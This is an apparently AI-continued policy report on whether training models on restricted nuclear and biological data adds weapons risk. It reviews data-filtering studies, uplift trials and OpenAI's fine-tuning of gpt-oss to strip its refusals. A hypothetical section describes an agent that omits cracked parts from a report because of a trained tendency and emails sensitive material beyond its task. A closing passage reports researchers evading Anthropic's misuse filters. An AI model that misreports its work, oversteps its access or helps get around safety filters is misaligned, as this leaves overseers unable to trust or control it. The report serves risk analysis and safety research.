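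A harmless document can contain a hazardous passage. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some French from English web pages that quoted French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a substitute and tried to remove medical knowledge without harming knowledge of biology.

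With medical tokens removed from its training data, the largest of these models (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead weakened it much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. When asked about bone cysts, one answered that they "are a type of bacteria". Results in subjects outside biology and medicine barely changed.

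It is unclear how much hazardous knowledge commercial models already lack. Several companies mention filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that gives precise details of what it removed or how well the removal worked. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, said of the companies, "They are incredibly secretive". Without a clear account of what a commercial model has already seen, it is harder to judge what restricted data would add.

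### Putting hazardous data in

OpenAI ran its experiment before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. Once the weights were public, the company would be unable to recall them or stop anyone from retraining them. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch.

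The team trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with requests it would normally refuse and for solving biology problems with a web browser. The added data included public question sets and in-house questions on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people rarely write down. Early trials showed that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published procedures for gpt-oss to find.

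OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the results with those of human specialists, and Wallace and colleagues give further comparisons with o3. OpenAI had judged o3, then one of its strongest models, below the company's "High" threshold, the point at which a model would give a novice real help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Human score | Retrained gpt-oss against humans | Against o3 |
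|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | about 20% (experts) | higher | lower |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | higher | lower |
| Multiple choice on tacit knowledge | 63% (strong individual expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two | about level |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | lower | lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | lower | lower |

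The retrained model was good at answering questions about biology but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. It was still worse than the human experts at finding errors in procedures, even though the team had built training data for that task.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to ending the model's refusals and letting it use a browser, rather than to new biological knowledge. Their parallel experiment in computer security supports this. In that experiment, the original model never refused, browsing rarely helped, and training on 264 security puzzles produced at most a slight gain on professional-level ones.

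A comparison of two OpenAI models also gives some evidence on how much the amount of biology in pretraining matters. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training text for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Its o4-mini model had similar general ability but was trained on the full amount. After the team removed both models' refusals in the same way, they did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the cut had no substantial effect, and that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

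But they did not try additional pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. They list this as something that could raise the scores further, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The weapons laboratories use continued pretraining on specialist documents with Chandler, so the most thorough public attempt to make a model more dangerous did not test the method most relevant to restricted data.

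OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model stayed below the High threshold. The company was judging its own work and wanted to release the model, though it showed the method to outside reviewers and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran separate tests and found the retrained model on average about as good as o3, and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had not retrained DeepSeek's model or the other rivals, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already do with those models. Current models are far stronger than all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the finding that tools and willingness contributed more than the added data may still hold.

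### Models of genes and proteins

Models other than chatbots can also be relevant to weapons. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported setting a drug-discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours, it proposed some 40,000 molecules, including known chemical warfare agents. The researchers made none of the molecules and needed no secret data to run the experiment.

Biological models learn from sequences of DNA or protein much as a chatbot learns from sentences. They depend heavily on data because biologists do not know the underlying rules well enough to program them directly (National Academies, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, 2025). The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, therefore left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield,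 Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 did poorly on tasks involving human viruses as a result. The protein model ESM3 showed a similar loss after its developers excluded viral proteins.

The exclusion gave limited protection against people who had the missing data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 on some of the excluded material, and its performance on several virus-related tasks improved. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that models can in some cases recover excluded knowledge quickly, and that some of the relevant information may be in the weights despite the filter. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that exclusion slows attackers but does not stop them, because the missing genomes are public.

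Nobody could say how much ability Evo 2 had lost through data filtering, because no unfiltered version existed for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements.

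Larger models generally do better on this test. On viral proteins, the unfiltered models' score rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The filtered models' score rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On all other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. The filter mattered more in larger models because they learn more from the same data.

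Training the filtered models on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost under $80 in computing, even for the largest model. When the team removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse at those families but stayed about as good at the rest. So anyone who wants a model to perform well on a particular family mostly needs data on that family. This is a small obstacle when the sequences are public, but could be a large one when a laboratory has never released the data.

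### Graded access to biological data

In 2026 several groups proposed controlling the data itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) set out the idea in *Science*. More than 100 researchers have endorsed it, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The longer version, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

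| Level | Data, in general terms | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed, with logs of who used what |
| 2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
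| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural forms, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. The proposal would also forbid exporting the weights of any model trained there on highly hazardous material. This treats the weights as about as sensitive as the data, which fits the evidence that weights can leak what they were trained on.

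Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear definitions, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, partly because committees that control access to human genetic data have sometimes taken months to decide. The controls would apply only to new data, since data already public can't be withdrawn. They would also lapse for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when doctors and vaccine makers need data fast. That exception makes sense for public health, but it releases new data on a pathogen just when laboratories are producing the most.

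The levels assume that training a model on measurements of what a virus does is more dangerous than training it on the virus's genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this because living systems are too complicated for a model to work out the behaviour from the sequence, but they say the assumption needs testing. Yet some models already predict how well a virus will do using only sequences. The lack of carry-over between viral families is more favourable to the proposal, though Maiwald is an author of both papers.

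*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework from the security organisation NTI that would limit who can use the riskiest biological AI tools, whatever data they were trained on. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) is concerned instead that American biological data is too scattered for researchers to use well, and proposes managed access as a way to share more of it.

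### From public text to classified data

If removing hazardous text makes a model worse at hazardous tasks, then adding hazardous classified text that no public model has seen would plausibly make it better. How much better depends on several things that these experiments did not test.

One limitation of these studies is that they relied on proxy tests. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet translates a change in score into a change in biological risk. Filtering training data can lower a score by several points without removing anything an attacker needs. A model could also learn an important secret without scoring higher on any public test, because nobody can publish a question whose answer is classified.

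The clearest results come from biology and medicine, where scientists depend on data because they can work out only a limited amount from theory. Physicists can calculate much more from published equations. Nuclear data may therefore add less to a model's abilities than the biology results suggest, except for measurements that calculation cannot replace.

Most of the models were small. The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion weights and the largest of the filtered protein models had 3 billion, while the largest version of Chandler has 70 billion. Rathi and Radford, and separately Maiwald and colleagues, found that missing data hurt larger models more, which suggests that restricted data would help a large model more than a small one. In the same studies, larger language models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to regain what they had lost, but larger protein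 models needed more. OpenAI halved some biology datasets for a much bigger model and saw no clear effect, but halving is a weak test because a fact that appears in forty documents still appears in about twenty.

The filtering studies compare a model trained on almost nothing about a subject with one trained on publicly available material, whereas a weapons laboratory starts with the second kind of model and trains it further on its own documents. If those documents mostly add detail to what textbooks already contain, the gain could be as hard to detect as the loss from OpenAI's cut. If they describe something that no public source covers, a better guide is the protein experiments, in which the models needed data on the subject itself.

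The amount of training data matters as well as its novelty. *Deep Ignorance* reports that a filtered model trained on 300 million tokens of specialist text was slow to learn what the unfiltered model had absorbed during pretraining. A laboratory's archive of similar size might also teach a model less than its owners or critics expect. Chandler has an advantage over those filtered models, however, because Llama has already learned the basic science and can relate new facts to it.

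Better reasoning could change all of these estimates. The *Deep Ignorance* team deliberately kept its models weak, stopping training once it could show a measurable difference and giving them no practice in working through problems. Current models can reason at length and search the web. They can also infer facts that no document states, as even an older model did in the experiment with the hidden cities. Filtering therefore protects less, because a model may be able to work out what the filter removed. Secret documents would also add less wherever their contents follow from published science. Reasoning helps much less in predicting the outcome of an experiment that nobody outside the laboratory has run.

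## What restricted data would add to public knowledge

A laboratory's archive can improve a model's answers without bringing anyone closer to a weapon. The argument that training on restricted data is dangerous needs four premises:

1. Public sources leave out something that people need in order to build a weapon.
2. Restricted data contains it.
3. A model trained on the data puts it in a form that people outside the laboratory can use.
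4. Lack of information is what currently holds attackers back.

Secret documents add little to a weapon's design if competent people can already work it out from library books, and more information of any kind adds little if they lack the material to build it. The argument that restricted data adds to the risk is therefore most convincing for a group that already has material and staff but keeps failing for reasons documented in that data.

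### What physicists designed from public sources

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because US officials were worried about the "Nth country", the state that might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that gets government records declassified, has published the surviving reports, which censors cut heavily.

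The physicists had security clearances because, under US law, any weapon design they produced would be secret from the start. But they had to avoid classified information, and they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited their report, explained that communicating in writing was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

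They finished their report in December 1966. It apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from. After their final briefing at Livermore, Frank told them the device would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

So a few able physicists could get from public sources to a workable design on paper in under three years. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory selected strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment tested only the design. Livermore never built the device, and the physicists never had to obtain plutonium. An appendix to their report put the typical cost of facilities to produce plutonium at $60 million in dollars of the time, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

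The physicists thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon (a hydrogen bomb) without testing. Public sources were therefore not enough for the more advanced weapon, partly because they lacked test results, which weapons laboratories have.

Dobson and Selden also did not know whether their design would work until someone who knew the secrets told them. An outsider with the same library would have had the same drawings but nobody to check them. A model trained on weapons data might be able to check them without reproducing any document. Even telling a user which of two ideas was wrong would be the kind of leak Livermore tried to prevent by requiring written messages.

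In 1976, the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips did something similar with far fewer resources. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, he needed a good mark in an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. His paper, which got an A, argued that a rogue group could easily build a small nuclear bomb. Time reports that his sources were all public but the assembled paper became top secret.

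Phillips showed that one student could find and combine the relevant public material. Nobody built his bomb, so it is unknown whether it would have worked, and a term paper doesn't need the detail required to manufacture one. The government's reaction suggests that it considered the combination more sensitive than the parts, as it also argued in court in the 1979 Progressive case. Energy Department reviewers also withheld the Nth Country Experiment's list of public sources.

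These two cases show that public sources already largely cover the basic concept of a simple nuclear weapon, and today's models have read far more than Dobson and Selden could. But a gap remains in what comes after the concept: test results, records of what fails, and the practical knowledge of how to make things. In biology, the gap is mainly in experiments that laboratories have never released.

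### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Restricted data can fill that gap only if someone wrote the missing knowledge down, and a well-known school of historians and sociologists doubts that anyone did. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains the distinction they draw between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can. People mostly acquire it by doing the work alongside someone who already knows how.

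MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to building the bomb. They concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to redo much of the work. In a summary for The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

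The most relevant cases are weapons programs that received secret documents and still struggled. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, describes several. Designers at Livermore, the weapons laboratory the United States opened in 1952, had access to all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge, but their first two tests failed. Soviet scientists had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enriched uranium from China in 1982, but this seems to have had little effect on how fast it developed its own bomb.

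These cases make it fairly clear that a blueprint is not enough, but each has weaknesses as evidence. Livermore's designers deliberately tried new materials and techniques, so they were not simply following instructions. The Soviet Union spent much of its four years building a nuclear industry, which it would have had to do whatever documents it had. The Pakistani case is the least complicated by other factors, but Dennis relies on news reports for it. None of these programmes received forty years of test results and explanations of failures, so the cases don't show how much a fuller record would have helped.

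Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar argument about biology in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied the large Soviet and American programmes and the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She found that success depended on experienced teams and on managers who let them work together, and that secrecy often hindered the work by keeping specialists from learning from one another. Restricted data would not provide good management, but a model trained on the whole archive might give a newcomer some of the answers that secrecy kept teams from sharing.

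The main reply to the tacit knowledge argument is that an archive preserves part of what people used to learn through apprenticeship. Besides designs, it contains records of tests, failures, complaints, repairs and arguments about what went wrong.

Even where the general method is public, restricted data could add records of failed attempts, including the conditions and what people tried next. A model trained on those records could help a newcomer diagnose a problem that took earlier specialists years to solve. The newcomer may still lack judgment that comes from hands-on practice, which written records often don't capture.

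Dennis's own examples suggest that tacit knowledge doesn't always remain tacit. Copying DNA by PCR once required a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine for it. Weapons designers have similarly put part of their experience into simulation software. Between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the reliability of that software, not to test a particular weapon. A weapons laboratory could use both the software and the test results to train a model.

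The weapons laboratories already depend on old records. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied American weapons scientists, described how they tried to train successors who would never see a nuclear test. One problem was how to understand test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been sitting in filing cabinets. Even experts who want this data find it hard to interpret. A model trained on the whole archive could probably help them by connecting an odd result with a memo that explains it. It would help much less if the user did not know that the result was odd.

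Restricted data therefore fills part of the gap. It is likely to be most useful for diagnosing failures and choosing between options, and least useful for hands-on skills. Frank thought in the 1960s that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring understanding is much harder. A model falls somewhere between supplying blueprints and transferring understanding, because a user can ask it for explanations.

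### What controlled trials show about using a model

Even if a model has learned the right information, it may not help a user who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers study this with controlled trials that compare a group using models with a group using only the internet. The difference in performance between the groups is called uplift. None of the published trials used a model known to have trained on restricted data, so they give only a baseline.

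Language models can greatly improve novices' accuracy on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet.

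The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Most of the novices were therefore not getting the best answers available from the models. Much of the trial's data also came from a small number of people, since only ten participants answered the written and multiple-choice questions.

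Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks: measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes, and measuring RNA. One group had the internet without AI, while the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

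Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models may still have helped a little. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

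So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% to finish without models and 27% with them, so they overestimated both the novices and how much the models would help them. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to get.

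Many people took the result as a sign that tacit knowledge is a barrier, and some of the evidence fits. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong fragments for the DNA task. The 2026 models the researchers tried gave more accurate advice.

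How much restricted data would have helped the novices depends on why they failed. Better data could have corrected wrong advice, but an archive of old experiments would not have done much for clumsy hands. The trial offers some evidence that wrong advice was the problem for at least some tasks, since participants did best with models on cell growing, where they could get usable step-by-step instructions. But the newer models apparently improved without any secret data, so better information does not have to come from a restricted archive.

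The barrier posed by tacit knowledge may also be lower than people assume. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that some biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's inexperience is a poor security strategy. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices learned it from the internet alone. The rest of the trial supports Jia and colleagues' argument less, because hardly anyone completed the whole sequence.

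Experts are probably also more important to watch than novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner. Experts can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. The argument applies even more strongly to restricted data, since advanced troubleshooting records are of little use to someone who hasn't reached the stage where those problems arise. The claim that a model makes secret knowledge usable is therefore plausible for trained people but still weak for beginners, although the models in the published laboratory trial are now well over a year old.

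### What holds attackers back in each field

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack. The other steps require materials, equipment, skill and the will to carry out the attack. How much each of these matters varies by field.

| Field | Material | Equipment | Skill | Information |
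|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Usually the main obstacle; scarce and heavily guarded | Large industrial plants for a state that makes its own material | Large teams with years of practice | Basic concepts are public; test results and simulation software are secret |
| Radiological | Hospitals and industry use it under licence | Much less than for a nuclear weapon | Mainly handling radiation safely | The science is public; security arrangements are not |
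| Chemical | Treaties and export controls cover the most dangerous substances | Ordinary industry uses much of it | Safe handling and production in quantity | Much is public; industrial know-how and old programme records often are not |
| Biological | Laboratories control their collections, and suppliers can screen DNA orders | Increasingly cheap | Many experts see it as the main obstacle; others disagree | Mostly published, apart from unreleased experiments |

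For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle to attackers seems to be getting high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, reaches this conclusion in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). It suggests that strengthening security at facilities may therefore do more good than focusing on what models can do. Nuclear security specialists at the Forum's 2025 workshops saw theft of material and sabotage of nuclear sites as the most serious risks, and both come before weapon design.

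The Forum chose to concentrate on theft and sabotage partly because it could not study weapon design without classified information. Its experts made an informed judgement that access to material is the main obstacle, but nobody at the workshops measured what secret design data would add. The workshops may also have included the meetings that Lackner and Kara organised, in which case the two reports that identify material as the main obstacle are not independent. However, the National Security Archive also calls access to material the most significant barrier, and histories of weapons programmes support this view.

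Guards and barriers protect the material better when an attacker doesn't know how a site is laid out or how its security operates, so owners keep those details secret. The Forum's experts worried that models could piece some of them together from public records. A model trained on the security records themselves would be a more direct problem. Someone who wants to steal material may therefore find restricted data about buildings and guards the most valuable, and a warhead archive almost irrelevant. Policies that grade data by how closely it concerns weapon design could underrate the risk from security records.

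The only large trial to cover all four fields found that the fields can differ considerably. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with limited training write attack plans for fictional scenarios. Some used an Amazon model not yet released, some had only internet search, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing how each had been written.

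Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. This required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring range, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise.

| Field | Model assistance that experts rated as expert-level teaching | Estimated chance of delivery, for plans made with the model | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
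| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical result shows that expert-level teaching does not necessarily produce a better plan than internet search does. The nuclear result is less informative than it looks, because the scenario involved smuggling material, not designing or building a weapon. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the reported chances are experts' guesses. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer passed the threshold in any field when retested.

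Information and skill are hardest to separate in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Even a large uplift in laboratory work would not raise the risk of an attack proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future version of the eight-week trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a human-caused outbreak being twice as likely.

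The value of restricted data also depends on what is already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack with either the new model Beam or the existing open-weight model Kimi K3. Those with Beam scored lower, though the trial was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The same design would be useful for studying restricted data because it compares a new model with one that attackers can already download. The best downloadable model is the relevant comparison, and these models keep improving.

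### Who would gain the most

A lone attacker or small group would probably gain the least from nuclear secrets, because they lack nuclear material and a workshop, and a better design would provide neither. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks but not nuclear ones. After the attacks of September 2001, however, Selden thought a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if it had technical skill and a lot of resources, though very few groups have both.

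Two kinds of restricted data could matter more to a small group. Security records could help it obtain material, and unpublished experiments could help it in biology, where material and equipment are less of an obstacle. The group would also need access to the model. Getting access to a weapons laboratory's model would take a theft, a leak or an insider, but a company might sell access to a model trained on its own biological data.

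States that already have nuclear weapons have their own archives and designers. A nuclear-armed rival that stole an American model would probably learn less about how to build a bomb than about how American bombs work and where they are weak. The theft would be a serious intelligence loss, but it wouldn't create a new nuclear power. For the state that owns the data, the model could preserve some of its designers' knowledge after they retire. Dennis writes that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer takes about ten years, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented when the last designers die, a model trained on the archive would make that less likely.

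A state that wants nuclear weapons but has none could gain the most from restricted data. It may have the reactors, money and competent physicists to eventually overcome the shortage of material that stops a small group, but it has no record of its own failures to learn from. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops such a programme, but makes it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. That delay gives diplomacy and sanctions time to work, and a model trained on records of other people's failures could shorten it.

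Such a state also has a particular reason to want test data. Its designers could learn whether a weapon works by testing it, but a nuclear test is hard to hide. Dennis argued that without testing, the Iranians would not know whether they had a working device or a useless lump of metal. He also wrote that Iran had apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers. Engineers might get some of the same help from a stolen model trained on decades of test results. Any number of them could use it at once, and there would be no visitor for intelligence agencies to follow.

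It is uncertain how much the model would save the engineers. They would still need to make the parts, and like the novices in the eight-week trial, they could not easily tell when the model was wrong. Pakistan got little help from having blueprints. But the Nth Country physicists needed only a few words from Frank to learn that their design would have worked, and a state that already had material and a finished design might need no more than that from a model.

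## When the model acts and when a person uses it

The novices in the eight-week laboratory trial asked a model questions and then did the work themselves. Many current models also run as agents, carrying out a task in a series of steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, without a person approving each one. An agent trained on restricted data could cause harm that nobody asked for, and preventing that requires different safeguards from preventing theft.

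### Three questions and four cases

When a model has contributed to a harm, it helps to ask who set the harmful goal, who supplied the missing steps in the plan, and who could have stopped it.

Suppose a weapons laboratory trains a model on forty years of records about why its warhead parts fail, and runs the model as an agent that can read files and send email. One of those parts is a bracket that tends to crack.

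In authorised use, an engineer with the right clearance asks the model why the latest brackets have cracked, and the model traces the fault to one batch of metal. The laboratory gave the engineer this job because a government wants the weapon to work, so people set the goal, whether or not one agrees with it.

In a case of misuse, a clerk with a valid login asks the same question on behalf of a foreign government whose own brackets keep cracking. The model gives the clerk the same answer, and a thief who had copied the weights would get it too.

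In a case of overreach, the engineer asks the agent to get prices for new brackets. The agent emails ten suppliers and attaches a page that nobody wanted to leave the laboratory, which explains what the bracket is for.

Finally, the model might pursue a harmful goal against its instructions. The engineer asks for a list of every cracked bracket, and the model leaves out half of them because its training has given it a tendency to keep these warheads from working. A "goal" here is a consistent tendency to bring about some result, which doesn't require feelings or wishes.

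| Case | Who set the harmful goal | Who supplied the missing steps | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised use | The government, if a better weapon counts as a harm | The engineer and the model | Managers, officials and lawmakers |
| Misuse | The clerk and the foreign government | Mostly the model | The laboratory, as long as the model stays on its machines |
| Overreach | Nobody | The model | Whoever connected the agent to outside email |
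| Model's own goal | The model, through training that nobody meant to have this effect | The model | The people who trained and tested it, or anyone who counts the brackets |

The engineer and the clerk type the same words, so a filter that reads only the conversation can't separate authorised use from misuse. The laboratory has to know who is asking and why. The incomplete list is also ambiguous, because the model may have made a mistake. The engineer would have to find out whether the model keeps leaving out the same kind of bracket, and even a clear pattern could come from a gap in the records.

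Training a model to refuse suspicious requests helps only against misuse. The engineer's requests are all legitimate, including the two that end badly.

### Designing weapons with AI

The US government has been fairly open about its plans for authorised use. In September 2026, NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, wrote in the online defence and strategy magazine War on the Rocks that the Genesis Mission will draw on the government's "unique classified datasets" and will be used to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production.

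Williams starts from a long-standing problem, which is that the weapons complex needs to respond quickly to surprises but a thermonuclear warhead takes years to develop. He wants the laboratories to devise weapons beyond those already planned, fast enough to influence what adversaries decide. He says the United States is in a "capabilities race" rather than an arms race, and that rivals have less reason to introduce a new kind of nuclear weapon if America can quickly field one of its own. But a rival might equally conclude that it needs the same ability.

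His main example is Aires Tide, an 11-foot test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. It is not a weapon. Engineers gave the specifications for the vehicle and its payloads to a commercial frontier model, which produced thousands of options. Simulations on a Livermore supercomputer narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the design over several rounds, and people made the final selection. A factory 3D-printed the body in metal.

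In May 2026, scientists dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah. NNSA (2026) called both flights successful and said the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to make than with traditional manufacturing. Williams, who counts the cost of each flight test, suggests a tenfold saving.

Williams writes that the Aires Tide engineers used a finished commercial model, so the project provides little information about training on restricted data. It does show that the laboratories already trust a model with a large part of a design, and training a model on their own records would be an obvious next step.

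Williams distinguishes sharply between designing warheads, where he thinks AI can do good, and deciding to use them, which only the President may do. War games give some reason to keep that decision with a person. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), every language model made nuclear threats, though they used tactical weapons less often and full nuclear war was rare. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests how frontier models handle escalation and arms control.

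The distinction is less helpful to people who object to the weapons themselves. A weapon's design determines a President's options, and a quicker or more specialised weapon might make its use more likely. Safeguards on the model would not settle this argument, because it is about policy.

People also had incomplete control over the design. Williams writes that they made the final selection, but that the vehicle's "principal designer was another machine". The engineers mostly chose among designs that had passed the simulations, so they might never have looked at a good design that the simulations wrongly rejected. A flight test could have revealed the fault in a bad design that passed, but the laboratories can't routinely explode a warhead to check it, so an error in its design could go unnoticed for much longer.

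Williams adds that not just anyone can get a useful weapon design out of AI. The laboratories' model has guardrails configured for national security work, and it runs on classified computers with no outside connection. But that isolation protects the model only while it stays on those computers. Williams doesn't say whether the laboratories have made the model refuse fewer requests so that their own engineers can work. If they have, a thief would get a model that already answers those requests.

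### Scientists whom Anthropic banned

The public evidence on misuse comes from commercial models, none of which is known to have been trained on weapons secrets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. In all five cases, the scientists had got around the company's rules on where people may use its models.

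One case began with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and better evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, and the company banned the accounts. Within days, the operator of the service the scientists were using regained access.

Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher had to use the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these gave only limited help, mostly with analysing data and planning studies.

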